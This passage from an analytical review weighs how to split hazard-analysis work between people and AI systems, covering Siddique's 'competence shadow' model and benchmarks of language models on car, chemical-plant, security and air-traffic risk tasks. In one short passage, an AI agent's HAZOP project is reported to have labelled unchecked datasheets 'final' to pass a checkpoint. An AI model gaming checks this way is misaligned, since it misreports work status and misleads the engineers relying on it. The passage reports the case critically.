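Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, rejected lists of strengths altogether. MABA-MABA, short for "men are better at, machines are better at", is the nickname of Fitts's list. Someone who divides work with such a list assumes that a machine can take over one task without changing the others. Dekker and Woods argued that automation transforms the work and forces people to change their skills and routines. They thought designers should spend less time on who does what and more on how people and machines can "get along together".

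The pipeline is an example of this. Before the company installed a detector, the operator watched pressure readings. Now the operator sorts alarms, nearly all of them false. Nobody's list included this job because it did not exist before. It requires some detection and some knowledge of consequences, but it also requires staying attentive from one false alarm to the next, which someone who is good at judging leaks might do badly.

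*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from past disasters, which can happen even when no component has failed. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 was safe because it had performed well in a military tanker. The MAX-8 version differed in ways that Boeing did not tell pilots about, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

One of their AI examples is a model for directing extra care to high-risk patients in the United States. Its developers used patients' healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients spend far less on healthcare than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Even if such a model forecast costs accurately and a nurse correctly gave extra care to the patients with the highest scores, the result would still be unfair, because predicted spending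 is treated as a measure of illness in the handover from the model to the nurse.

Much of the work on levels of automation also covers only one person and one machine, according to *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types*. But a gas leak alarm may involve a control room, a field crew, the fire service and gas supply planners. An arrangement that suits the control room operator may leave the field crew not knowing why they have to dig up a street.

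*The ironies of human factors* (2025), an article on Dekker's website, argues that Fitts's discipline compared people with machines and then tried to make people as reliable as the machines through training, design and automation. An operator whose main job is to confirm alarms quickly and consistently is held to a similar standard.

In 2008 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to Dekker and Woods, and to a later paper in which Dekker and Hollnagel dismissed concepts such as workload, trust and situation awareness as "folk models". They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, bodily responses and self-reports, and that the critics had caricatured the four-stage model. They had already accepted the critics' main premise in 2000, when they wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". The two sides mostly disagree about whether designers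 can measure and predict that change well enough to plan for it.

De Winter and Dodou defend Fitts's list. They argue that theories of coordination are hard to prove wrong and don't help an engineer decide whether to automate something. More detailed allocation methods give exact answers, but only to narrow problems. One of them uses the driver's age, the car's speed and the curve of the road to calculate how long to delay messages to the driver. Fitts's list is simple and general, and it broadly describes how industry divides work, with machines doing routine tasks and people handling diagnosis, planning and decisions. A 1997 review by Older and colleagues found that practitioners still used the list or variants of it more than any other technique.

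But this defence is too weak to support the proposed split. De Winter and Dodou treat the list as a theory that explains choices designers have already made, and say that its aim is not to guide engineering decisions. Designers may leave diagnosis to people because people do it better or because nobody has automated it yet, and either reason would produce the same pattern. Fitts himself was more critical of the list. In 1962 he described it as a "trap" he had fallen into and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

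The critics are right that comparing abilities one at a time can't show how a joint arrangement will perform. But as the defenders argue, someone still has to choose an arrangement, and a useful theory should make it possible to tell which one is better and by how much.

### The competence shadow

Siddique attempts to do this for one task, writing a hazard analysis with the help of an AI system. The March 2026 paper divides the competence of a safety engineer into five kinds:

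- Domain knowledge covers the physics of the system and how failures spread through it.
- Standards expertise covers the rules and how to get a product approved.
- Operational experience comes from repairing real systems and investigating incidents.
- Contextual understanding means recognising how the same fault can be minor in one setting and deadly in another.
- Judgement is the ability to assess severity and likelihood.

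Few people have all five kinds of competence. A compliance specialist may know a car safety standard by heart without understanding control systems well enough to recognise a new kind of failure, and an academic may know the physics but have seen few systems fail in use. Companies therefore put together teams to cover all five. Siddique thinks AI systems are best at work that depends on standards and documents, and weakest in the last three kinds of competence.

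Siddique treats both likelihood and severity as matters of judgement and so would leave both to people, whereas the proposal assigns likelihood to the machine. Meehl's comparisons, in which formulas usually matched or beat experts at prediction, count against Siddique on likelihood where good records exist, but there may be no such records for a new kind of robot.

A reviewer who reads an AI draft may fail to think of hazards that they would have found alone, and Siddique calls this loss the "competence shadow". An AI system that had learned from general robotics literature might list collisions and mechanical failures for a care robot, for example, and the reviewer might then never consider how a person with dementia would behave around it. Siddique describes four causes and gives each a number for the share of the reviewer's ability that remains:

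| Cause | What happens | Share left |
|---|---|---|
| Scope framing | The draft's categories make other kinds of hazard harder to think of | 0.8 |
| Attention allocation | The reviewer spends most of the time checking what the AI listed | 0.3 |
| Confidence asymmetry | The reviewer drops some hazards because the AI did not list them | 0.7 |
| Time compression | Managers see a draft appear in minutes and cut the schedule, for example from 40 hours to 24 | 0.6 |

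Siddique multiplies the four numbers and gets 0.10, so a reviewer would keep about a tenth of their ability to find what the AI missed.

### Four working arrangements

To compare four ways to use the AI, the model calculates Q, the share of all real hazards that each would find. One person working alone finds a given hazard with probability q_h = 0.85, and the AI alone with probability q_AI = 0.65. If a robot has 100 hazards, the person would find 85 and the AI 65.

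In the first arrangement the AI drafts and a person reviews. Siddique describes this as the dominant pattern in practice. With one reviewer, and with s for the product of the four shares in the table,

Q = q_AI + (1 − q_AI) × s × q_h

The AI finds 65 hazards and misses 35. An unaffected reviewer would find about 30 of those 35, for a total of 95. A reviewer with only a tenth of that ability left finds three, for a total of 68, and the company would have done better without the AI. With k reviewers, s × q_h becomes 1 − (1 − s × q_h)^k.

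In the second arrangement k people and the AI each analyse the system without seeing one another's work, and a lead analyst then combines the results:

Q = 1 − ρ × q_shared − (1 − ρ) × (1 − q_h)^k × (1 − q_AI)

The term ρ × q_shared represents blind spots that everyone shares. Siddique sets ρ to 0.3 and q_shared to 0.4, so no one finds 12 of the 100 hazards. Three analysts together find nearly all the others, for a total of 88.

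The AI does only clerical work in the third arrangement, such as formatting tables and cross-checking them against a standard:

Q = q_h × (1 − ε × δ)

Here ε is the probability that a task which looked clerical turns out to involve a safety judgement, and δ is the share of hazards that such a mistake affects. With ε at 3% and δ at 50%, the person's 85 hazards fall to about 84, and Siddique estimates that the team saves 30% of the time it spends on clerical tasks. If ε rises to 15%, the total falls to 79 (the paper rounds it to 80).

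In the fourth the person works first and then asks the AI what is missing:

Q = q_h + (1 − q_h) × η_accept × (1 − ρ_rev) × q_AI

The person finds 85 hazards and misses 15. The person's list influences the AI, which reduces its ability to find the missed hazards by 30% (ρ_rev = 0.3), so it finds about seven of the 15. The person accepts 70% of these suggestions (η_accept = 0.7), or about five, which brings the total to 90.

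### How well the numbers hold up

Siddique says that the parameters are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering, and calls for controlled studies to measure them. The totals of 68, 88, 84 and 90 are therefore worked examples of what follows from certain assumptions, not evidence of how safety teams perform.

Siddique also says that the conclusions hold for a wide range of values. This is largely true of the warning about AI drafts. To match the 85 hazards that a person finds alone, the reviewer of a 65-hazard draft must find 20 of the missing 35, which takes about 67% of their normal ability. If each of the four causes reduced that ability by only 10%, the reviewer would keep 66% and still fall just short. But Siddique presents the multiplication of the four effects as a result, when it is an assumption that enters the model as a definition. Siddique also says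 that a shorter schedule makes the other three effects worse, so the four aren't independent.

The 0.3 for attention is the most doubtful number and has the largest effect. It implies that someone who spends 30% of their time looking for new hazards finds 30% of what they would find if they spent all their time looking. People probably find the obvious hazards first, so they would find more than 30%.

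One of the printed results is wrong. Siddique derives how capable the AI must be for a reviewed draft to do as well as a person alone:

q_AI ≥ q_h × (1 − s) / (1 − s × q_h)

The March 2026 version gives the threshold as 0.74, but with the paper's own numbers the formula gives 0.84. A threshold of 0.74 would be right if the reviewer kept about half of their ability instead of a tenth. The mistake could matter because Siddique wants independent safety assessors to check whether a tool meets this threshold. An AI that finds 80 of 100 hazards would pass at 0.74, yet the reviewed draft would contain only 82 hazards, three fewer than the person would have found alone.

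The 88% for independent analyses also needs a closer look, because it comes from three analysts while the 68% comes from one reviewer. The same formula gives these results for other teams:

| Team | Hazards found |
|---|---|
| One analyst, no AI | 77.5% |
| One analyst and the AI | 84.3% |
| Three analysts, no AI | 87.8% |
| Three analysts and the AI | 87.9% |

Removing the AI from the team of three lowers the result by less than 0.2 points, so almost all of the gain comes from the extra people. The first row should be 85%, the figure Siddique assumes for one person. It is lower because the formula subtracts shared blind spots even when there is only one person. The comparison with AI drafts still holds after these corrections. Three reviewers of an AI draft would find 73%, while three independent analysts and the AI would find 88%. With one person, the figures are 68% and 84%.

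The formula may also underrate the AI. It assumes that the AI misses the same hazards as the people, so 12 hazards remain hidden no matter how many analysts there are or how good the AI is. But a team might want an AI on an independent analysis because it could find hazards that people miss. Siddique argues that competence has five dimensions and can't be reduced to one number, but the formulas use one number for the person and one for the AI. They can't represent a case in which the AI can recall every clause of the standard and the engineer knows the building.

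The top result, 90% when people go first, depends on giving them enough time. Siddique's definition of this arrangement includes time compression in the person's first analysis, but the formula omits it. If managers cut the time by 40%, as in the first arrangement, the person finds 51 hazards instead of 85 and the total falls to 67, slightly below the 68 for the AI draft. Without any cut, the totals are 90 when people go first and 70 for the AI draft. The advantage therefore comes partly from the order of work and partly from the protected schedule.

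In summarising the paper, Siddique claims that whether a tool helps or harms depends "entirely on how it is used, not how capable it is". But under the formulas, capability also matters. If the AI found 95 of the 100 hazards, a reviewed draft would contain about 95, while the people-first arrangement would find about 92 because people would still reject some of the AI's good suggestions. The two arrangements would find the same number if the AI found about 91. Tests of language models on hazard analysis can show how far a particular system is from that level, although its score may differ from one product to another.

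All four formulas count only how many real hazards a team finds, with no penalty for false ones. An AI that listed everything imaginable would therefore score perfectly, but leave the engineers with thousands of entries to check. The model also leaves out how likely or severe each hazard is, so missing a risk of pinched fingers counts as much as missing a risk of fire. It doesn't cover what anyone should do about a hazard either. Since nobody has a complete list of hazards for a new product, researchers who wanted to measure Q would have to use an older product whose failures are now known.

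For writing a hazard analysis, the proposed split is the first of the four arrangements, in which the AI finds the hazards and people take over from there. If the AI finds 65% of hazards, nearly the opposite arrangement does better in the model, with people looking first and the AI looking for what they missed. This result does not apply to live monitoring, because it assumes a person who finds 85% of hazards unaided. Bainbridge's point about vigilance suggests that nobody watching a quiet pipeline display would do so well. If the watcher caught only 30% of leaks, the AI would need to catch 28% for the first arrangement to break even. A detector that caught 65% would more than double the number of leaks found, even if the watcher added almost nothing.

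## Tests of AI systems on hazard analysis

Siddique's formulas depend on the share of real hazards that an AI system finds by itself, which researchers can measure only by testing. Without a complete list of hazards to score against, most compare the system's answers with an analysis that experts have already written. A high score then means the system agrees with the experts, so it is evidence of accuracy only if the experts are right.

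### Three thousand car hazards

SAFARI, a benchmark from the car industry, covers most steps of a risk assessment. Wu and colleagues built it from 3,000 cases that certified safety engineers had analysed in workshops for real vehicle projects. Every case concerns the same malfunction, unrequested drive force, but the road, weather, speeds and other people nearby vary.

One study tested nine language models: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash, two versions of DeepSeek V4, two of Qwen 3.5, GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.7. Stronger models have since appeared. Each model first described the hazardous event, the hazard and the people at risk. It then rated severity, exposure and controllability, and the standard's lookup table turned the three ratings into a safety level. Each model did this in two set-ups, making 18 in all. It saw three solved cases in both, and in the second it also had to write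 out its reasoning before answering.

Without written-out reasoning, the models scored between 0.956 and 0.999 out of 1 at naming the people at risk. This task was easy because each case description already included the other road users. The models did far worse at explaining how the malfunction would lead to harm in each situation, where the best score was 0.200. In one example, the engineers described a car that accelerates by itself on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model described a straight road and left out the slope and the distance. The scenario printed in the paper mentions the distance but no slope, so the model may have lost marks partly for omitting a fact it wasn't given.

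Another language model, Qwen3.6-Max, gave these scores by comparing each answer with the engineers' version. On a sample of 180 answers, its scores agreed closely with those of certified engineers. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models write plausible accounts of hazards but rate the risks poorly. Calling the accounts plausible seems generous, since the best score for the causal account was 0.200. An account that reads well can still omit a detail needed to rate the risk.

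### Severity scored higher than exposure

For the ratings, Wu and colleagues use a measure called macro-F1, which gives rare grades the same weight as common ones. For each grade, precision is the share of the model's uses of that grade that are correct, and recall is the share of the cases with that grade that the model gets right. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

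Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each grade. Suppose that half of 1,000 hazards need no special safety measures and the rest are spread over grades A, B and C. A model that puts every hazard in the no-measures grade is right half the time. Its F1 is 0.67 for that grade and zero for the other three, so its macro-F1 is only 0.17.

Wu and colleagues also wrote a few simple rules for comparison. The severity rule gives the worst grade if a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, and otherwise bases the grade on the difference in speed between the vehicles.

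| Rating | Simple rules | Best model | Set-ups that the rules beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.444 | 0.514 (GPT-5.5) | 12 of 18 |
| Exposure | 0.113 | 0.318 (Qwen3.5-397B) | 0 of 18 |
| Controllability | 0.145 | 0.216 (GPT-5.5) | 13 of 18 |
| Safety level | 0.171 | 0.261 (GPT-5.5) | 5 of 18 |

When the models answered without written-out reasoning, all nine scored higher on severity than on exposure. Severity is a consequence and exposure is a likelihood, so this is the reverse of what the proposed split assumes.

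The models did worst on controllability, which doesn't clearly belong to either AI detection or human judgement. It affects how likely an injury is, but rating it means predicting how a driver or pedestrian would react. In one case, a pedestrian or cyclist was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing down. The engineers rated the situation easy to control and arrived at level B. The model gave the same ratings for severity and exposure but the worst grade for controllability, which raised the result to level D. A carmaker that used the model's result would have spent a lot on unnecessary safety engineering.

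The comparison between severity and exposure calls for caution because the simple rules also scored much higher on severity, which suggests that severity was easier to read off these particular descriptions. The best model improved on the rules by only 0.07 for severity but by about 0.2 for exposure, although a better exposure rule might have reduced the gain on exposure. The grades are also distributed differently for each rating, which alone can raise or lower a macro-F1 score.

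The correct answers in the benchmark are expert opinion and are not based on traffic counts or injury records. Two engineers reviewed each case and agreed on about 90% of the labels, and a senior colleague settled the rest. But the engineers were checking existing labels, and people probably agree more when they check a rating than when they each assign one independently. The ranking might also change for another malfunction, such as brake failure.

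Exposure depends on how often cars are in a given situation, and the models had no driving statistics to consult, though a carmaker could supply them. The low score is evidence against asking a language model to guess a frequency from a written description. It is only weak evidence about a leak detector, which estimates a probability from sensor readings and past leaks.

Earlier work on FMEA found a similar weakness. Collier and colleagues asked product safety professionals to assess tables that ChatGPT 3.5 had drafted in 2023. The professionals rated its likelihood scores poor or fair in 16 of 23 assessments and its severity scores poor or fair in 13 of 24. One of them thought it had scored every hazard as too likely and too hard to detect. The difference between the likelihood and severity results could easily be chance, and the model is long out of date. But a later review, *AI- and Ontology-Based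 Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), still describes language models' scores for severity, occurrence and detection as inconsistent and in need of human checking.

### More reasoning and more dismissed hazards

Asking the models to write out their reasoning made them dismiss more hazards. Among the cases the engineers had placed at level A, B or C, the share that the models rated as needing only ordinary quality management rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. For level C, the highest in the benchmark, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

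Qwen3.5-122B gave the correct safety level in 23.7% of cases without written-out reasoning and in 53.3% with it, the best result of any set-up. But hazards that need no special measures are common in the benchmark, so a model that dismisses more of them is right more often. A company that chose its system by accuracy alone might well choose one that overlooks serious hazards.

Writing out their reasoning also lowered every model's score on severity, leaving all nine below the simple severity rules. Scores on exposure rose for some models and fell for others. At least three of the nine then scored higher on exposure than on severity, so which of the two a model rates better depends partly on the prompt. Reasoning reduced errors in estimating the time between the fault and the harm for every model except GPT-5.5. Wu and colleagues don't establish why reasoning helped there and hurt elsewhere.

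The rating step is simpler in machinery safety. ISO 13849-1 has only two grades each for severity, frequency of exposure and the possibility of avoiding harm, and a chart turns the eight combinations into five levels from a to e. For example, an electric arc that could cause a slight burn is rated b if workers seldom encounter it but could scarcely avoid it. Language models with the chart in their prompt classify such hazards almost perfectly when the description uses the standard's own terms. They do worse without the chart, particularly if an engineer has described the hazard in everyday words. A few lines of ordinary code can apply the chart, so the useful skill is judging from a description whether a worker could avoid the harm. This judgement resembles the controllability rating, on which the models did worst in the car benchmark.

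### Chemical plants and control loops

A HAZOP requires more invention than a rating does, because the team has to think of causes and safeguards for each deviation. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same drawing of a plant's pipes and instruments and asked for a complete worksheet. All four models' worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. HAZOP worksheets share a lot of vocabulary, so a scenario can probably resemble an expert's while giving the wrong cause for a pressure rise.

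Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. Between 7 and 13 of these would be valid at the shares Lee and colleagues found, and engineers would have to find and discard the rest, work that Siddique's formulas leave out. The shares also can't serve as Siddique's figure for what the AI finds alone, because they measure how much of the worksheet is valid. A short worksheet could be entirely valid and still omit most of the plant's hazards.

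Most of the safeguards the four models proposed were procedures, such as instructions to an operator, and few were changes to the equipment. By contrast, when ChatGPT 3.5 had been tested on household products, Collier and colleagues classified 63 of its 114 suggestions as attempts to eliminate the hazard. Some were impractical, such as a hammer with built-in eye protection.

Researchers have tried more elaborate methods since GPT-4o came out in 2024. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) used a series of prompts and worked examples to guide a model through the analysis of a portable water production system. Experts on the system judged the output's coverage, accuracy and usefulness, which is more informative for an engineer than measuring its similarity to another document.

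*ChemE-as-Code* (2026) uses an AI agent, a language model that carries out a long series of tasks by itself. For the design of an ammonia plant, the agent produced a HAZOP with 72 scenarios, 59 safeguards and 46 recommended actions. Of its 104 risk ratings, 59 were high or very high. No HAZOP team has met to review the study, so it doesn't show how accurate the agent's analysis is. A reviewer found that datasheets for the plant's equipment had been labelled "final" to pass a project checkpoint, although the project's own rule was that a completed sheet remains a draft until someone has checked it. An engineer who relied on the label would have skipped sheets that still needed checking.

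Analysts use another method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to look for harm that can arise even when every part works as designed. They draw the system as a set of control loops, such as a pump and the software that switches it on and off. For each command, they ask how it could cause harm if it were missing, wrong, badly timed, too long or too short. Each step uses the results of the one before, so an error in the drawing affects everything that follows.

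In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell, Sujan and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and a related method without help. ChatGPT gave fuller answers and followed the requested format more closely than Gemini. But both systems treated problems in isolation and failed to build on their own earlier answers, a serious weakness in a step-by-step method. Newer agents that store their work in files may have less trouble with this.

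Ordinary software can also keep track of the steps. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA tool in which a language model supplies the content and other programs check it. Its developers applied STPA to the tool itself, treating the model, the checking programs and the engineer on call as controllers. They found hazards such as a report being emailed before its errors are resolved, and a tampered system description steering the analysis. They then wrote 29 rules and linked each to the code that enforces it. Rules like these can prevent the tool from skipping a step, but they can't ensure that it finds the right hazards at each one.

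### Lower ratings than security professionals gave

In computer security, two studies compared models with people. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) invented a company that wanted to become a business partner and wrote its answers to 18 security questions. Fifty professionals and five models (Claude Opus 4.1, ChatGPT 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V3.1) rated the risk behind each answer from 0 to 10. The professionals' ratings averaged 3.60 and the models' averaged 1.94.

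The two groups largely agreed on which answers were more worrying. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean that the ratings rose and fell exactly together. Both groups gave their highest average rating to the company's software inventory, which covered only 85% of the programs and which staff updated by hand.

Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate risk, but the company is fictional, so there is no true risk to compare the ratings with. Most of the company's answers were reassuring (it had anti-malware software on every device, for example), and a low rating may have been right. Only 21 of the 50 professionals worked in information security, and five of those specialised in risk management. A single risk score also combines how likely a breach is with how bad it would be, so the gap between the models' and the professionals' scores could come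 from different views of either, or from using the ten-point scale differently.

The more senior professionals gave an average rating of 3.87, against 3.12 for the others. The paper says every model differed significantly from the less senior group, but its test results show that ChatGPT, at 2.92, did not. If incident records showed that the senior professionals were right, a company could still use the models' ranking and adjust the ratings upwards. Elkan recommended something similar for classifiers that rank cases well but give poor probabilities.

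Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, separated likelihood from consequence. They wanted to know how much AI tools would help criminals who attack small and medium-sized companies with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Nine security experts made estimates, discussed them and then revised them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated the same figures while playing five invented experts with different backgrounds. The yearly damage is the product of four factors:

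number of attackers × attacks per attacker × probability of success × damage per successful attack

Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of the other three factors were often lower, by as much as 70%. Because the factors are multiplied together, a model that puts all three at half the experts' values will estimate an eighth of the damage, even if it agrees exactly on the probability. In the study, the experts' estimate of how much AI would increase the total risk was in some cases more than ten times Claude's.

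The results divide more clearly by whether a quantity has an upper limit than by the proposed split between likelihood and damage. Claude matched people on probability but not on damage, which fits the split, but it also differed from the experts on the number of attackers and the attacks per attacker. Those belong to likelihood because they determine how often harm occurs. A probability can't exceed 1, which limits how far apart two estimates can be, while an estimate of damage has no upper limit. The experts also differed more among themselves on the quantities with no upper limit.

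Claude was told that the criminals' AI tool could solve a given hacking problem and all the easier ones. A tool that can solve harder problems should therefore be at least as useful to them, but Claude sometimes estimated that it would help less, a fault that can be seen without consulting an expert. The experts' estimates of total risk rose steadily with the difficulty of the problems. Murray and colleagues suggest that this may be because the experts saw all the problems at once.

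### Forecasts that events can check

Agreement with experts doesn't show that an AI system is right, but its forecasts can be checked against what happens. Metaculus, a forecasting site, compares the probabilities that people and AI systems give for future events. In spring 2025, professional forecasters still had a clear lead in its contests. Murray and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models gave reasonable but not fully accurate forecasts. AI systems have improved a great deal since both results, so neither shows how they compare with people now.

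Contests like these can give better evidence of how well AI systems estimate likelihood than any of the hazard studies, because they are scored against real events. But a system that forecasts news events well may still do poorly on the exposure ratings for cars, where the models had only a short description and three examples.

Forecasting contests are also a weak test for rare events. If one forecaster gives a leak a probability of 0.1%, another gives 0.01%, and no leak occurs, their scores will be almost identical. But if a missed leak would cost the pipeline operator $100 million, the threshold for a shutdown is about 0.05%, so the operator would shut the line down on the first forecast but not the second. A contest would need many thousands of similar questions to show which forecaster was right.

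### Weighting mistakes by their consequences

Most of the scores so far count every mistake equally. In air traffic control, a wrong altitude can cause a collision, whereas a wrong name for the next controller may cause a delay of only a few seconds. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) therefore weighted mistakes by how much they matter. They gave eight models 500 transcribed instructions from controllers to pilots and asked them to identify each action, such as a climb, and its details. The models were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen-plus and two smaller Qwen3 models, and stronger ones have since appeared.

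The weights came from 40 air traffic controllers in China, Singapore and India, who rated how serious it would be to miss each kind of information. An aircraft's callsign, its altitude and its runway have a weight of 1. A condition such as "after passing RIVER" has 0.5, and the name of the next controller has 0.2. The score for an action is

score = exp( Σ wᵢ log(ε + mᵢ) / Σ wᵢ )

where wᵢ is the weight of a detail and mᵢ is 1 if the model got it right and 0 if it didn't. The tiny number ε, set at 0.00001, is there because zero has no logarithm.

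If an instruction contains a callsign, an altitude and a condition, a model that misses only the condition scores 0.8 on an ordinary weighted average but 0.1 on this formula. A model that misses only the altitude scores 0.6 on the average and 0.01 on the formula. The formula prevents several correct minor details from making up for a dangerous mistake.

GPT-5.4, the best of the eight, scored 0.737 on a standard measure and 0.541 on this one. Chang and colleagues take the difference as a sign that standard measures make models look safer than they are. The drop comes from the formula's near-zero score for an action with any important detail missing, not from the controllers' weights. When Chang and colleagues used the same weights in an ordinary average, GPT-5.4 scored 0.774, slightly more than on the standard measure. The choice of ε partly determines how low the formula's score is when a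 detail is missing. With ε at 0.01, missing the altitude would give 0.16 instead of 0.01.

Some evidence supports being this strict. Controllers rated how acceptable 200 of the models' answers were, and their ratings correlated more strongly with the new score (0.68) than with the weighted average (0.59) or the standard measure (0.44). The choice of score also affects how the models rank. Claude Haiku 4.5 came sixth of the eight on the standard measure but fourth on the new score, ahead of two models that had recognised more of the details.

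A second test measured whether models can tell how serious a mistake is. Pilots repeat each instruction back to the controller. Chang and colleagues wrote 1,000 of these replies, most with a planted error, and had models grade each one as correct or as a high, critical or extreme risk. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-plus had scored almost the same on the first test, at 0.338 and 0.343. On the second, GPT-4o-mini rated the risk too low in 45.9% of the replies, compared with 4.9% for Qwen-plus. Qwen-plus also got nearly half the grades wrong, but mostly by rating the risk too high.

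Three small models gave the right grade in 24% to 38% of cases before training on about 2,900 examples and in 91% to 94% afterwards. The type of error determines the grade in this test, so the models were learning to apply human values that people had already stated as a ranking. The pipeline operator could similarly state values as two costs for a machine to apply.

Chang and colleagues also compared two ways of training Qwen3-8B to understand instructions. With ordinary training, the model scored 0.515 on the consequence-weighted measure and 0.700 on the standard one. Training that gave more weight to mistakes in the critical details raised these scores to 0.686 and 0.772. Elkan advised developers to leave the consequences of errors out of the training data and account for them afterwards, but that works only if the system outputs a probability to compare with a threshold. A model that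 outputs only an altitude gives no such probability, so its developers may have to build the consequences into the training.

Even after training, the three small models graded 6% to 8% of the pilots' replies too low. The untrained Qwen-plus graded a smaller share too low, although it was much less accurate overall.

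## How well people judge likelihood and consequences

The proposed split and most tests of AI systems on hazard analysis both assume that experts judge consequences well. One way to check this assumption is to have several expert teams assess the same plant separately. If their answers differ a hundredfold, at least some of the teams must be badly wrong.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

European researchers have run several exercises of this kind. *Benchmark study for a flammable liquid depot* (Lenoble, Kooi and Antoine, 2009) compares two assessments of one depot. *Benchmark exercise on risk assessment methods* (Ham, Marangon and colleagues) uses an imaginary hydrogen refuelling station. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports on the ASSURANCE project, in which seven teams from six countries assessed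 a plant that stores ammonia for a fertiliser factory.

The ammonia arrives by ship, pipeline and truck. One refrigerated tank holds 15,000 tonnes, and ten pressurised tanks hold 100 tonnes each. The teams visited the site once, asked the staff questions and received the same documents. Each team then looked for hazards and calculated the risks with its own methods, data and software. For a direct comparison, the teams also assessed 11 specified accidents, such as a tank truck rupturing.

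The teams did well at finding hazards. Their lists differed a great deal in detail, but every team identified the most important hazardous events.

The teams agreed much less about how often accidents would happen. For the rupture of one ten-inch pipe, the highest estimate was 20,000 times the lowest. Much of this difference arose because the teams didn't know the site. They had assumed pipe lengths from 10 to 900 metres and disagreed about how much of the year the pipe was in use. The project's coordinators then gave everyone the same pipe lengths, operating hours and numbers of deliveries. When the teams recalculated, the highest estimate for the ten-inch pipe was only six times the lowest.

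The spread of estimates narrowed for seven of the 11 accidents. Lauridsen and colleagues say that most estimates then differed by a factor of 10 to 100, with one exception, but their figures show three more accidents where the estimates differed by a factor of more than 200. The spread grew for the rupture of a tank truck because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold.

The exception was the arm that unloads ammonia from trucks, where the highest estimate was still 14,000 times the lowest. One team had considered four causes, including a truck moving while still connected. It found failure data for only one of them and guessed the rest, and those guesses made up most of its total. Without that team, the highest estimate would be about 40 times the lowest. Lauridsen and colleagues call that team's estimate exceptionally pessimistic, but nobody knows the true rate, and a truck that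 moves too soon can break the arm.

### Whether likelihood or consequences varied more

For consequences, the teams calculated how far downwind the gas would be strong enough to kill 1% of people within half an hour. The table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest for six of the 11 accidents.

| Accident | Spread in frequency | Spread in distance |
|---|---|---|
| Truck unloading arm breaks | 14,000 | 3 |
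| Truck tank ruptures | 3,133 | 7 |
| Ship's tank ruptures | 248 | 154 |
| Refrigerated tank ruptures | 100 | 19 |
| Pressurised tank ruptures | 33 | 7 |
| Ten-inch refrigerated pipe ruptures | 6 | 43 |

Estimates of frequency varied more than estimates of distance in 10 of the 11 accidents. The median spread was 44 for frequency and about 10 for distance. This seems to support the proposed split, since people agreed more about consequences than about likelihood.

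But the number of people harmed depends on the area the gas covers. If a cloud keeps its shape as it grows, one that reaches ten times as far covers a hundred times the area. Measured by area, the consequences varied more than the frequencies in seven of the 11 accidents. The exercise therefore gives no clear reason to trust people more with consequences.

Lauridsen and colleagues also rated how much each source of disagreement affected the calculated risk. Only differences in how the teams defined the accident, a source on the consequence side, received the top rating. The teams predicted the consequences of different events when they assessed a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank. Some assumed that all the ammonia escaped into the air at once. Others assumed the concrete wall around the tank held the liquid and only vapour escaped through the damaged roof. One team assumed 40%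 of the roof had broken.

In other cases the science was unsettled. When ammonia spills from a ship's tank onto water, some dissolves and some evaporates. The teams' estimates of the share that evaporates ranged from 8% to 60%, and their danger distances in the least favourable weather ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres.

The teams used computers but not AI. Their gas-cloud programs used similar physics, so much of the variation came from the analysts' assumptions, such as how quickly someone would close a valve. In this setting, leaving the judgement of consequences to people means letting them choose what to put into a model.

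A planner keeping homes out of the lethal zone around a pressurised tank would draw the line at 570 metres using one team's figures and at 3,800 metres using another's. Some decisions depended less on which team's figures were used. The Dutch rule for such plants allows accidents that kill N or more people to happen at most 10⁻³/N² times a year, so an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times rarer. At a frequency of once in 100,000 years, the limit is ten deaths. The teams' estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000, so all of them were over the limit, though the coordinators had invented a dense population near the plant.

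The teams also largely agreed on which accidents were the most and least likely, much as language models and security professionals ranked answers similarly while disagreeing about the level of risk. One team ranked the accidents quite differently because it counted the safety barriers that would have to fail instead of estimating frequencies, and a count leaves out how strong each barrier is.

Experts may not realise how uncertain their estimates are. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier exercise on system reliability in which each team's stated margin of error was much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. A machine that understated its uncertainty this much would fail a calibration test. None of these exercises can show which team was closest to the truth, and teams that agree may share the same mistake.

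### Raters who disagree about the same event

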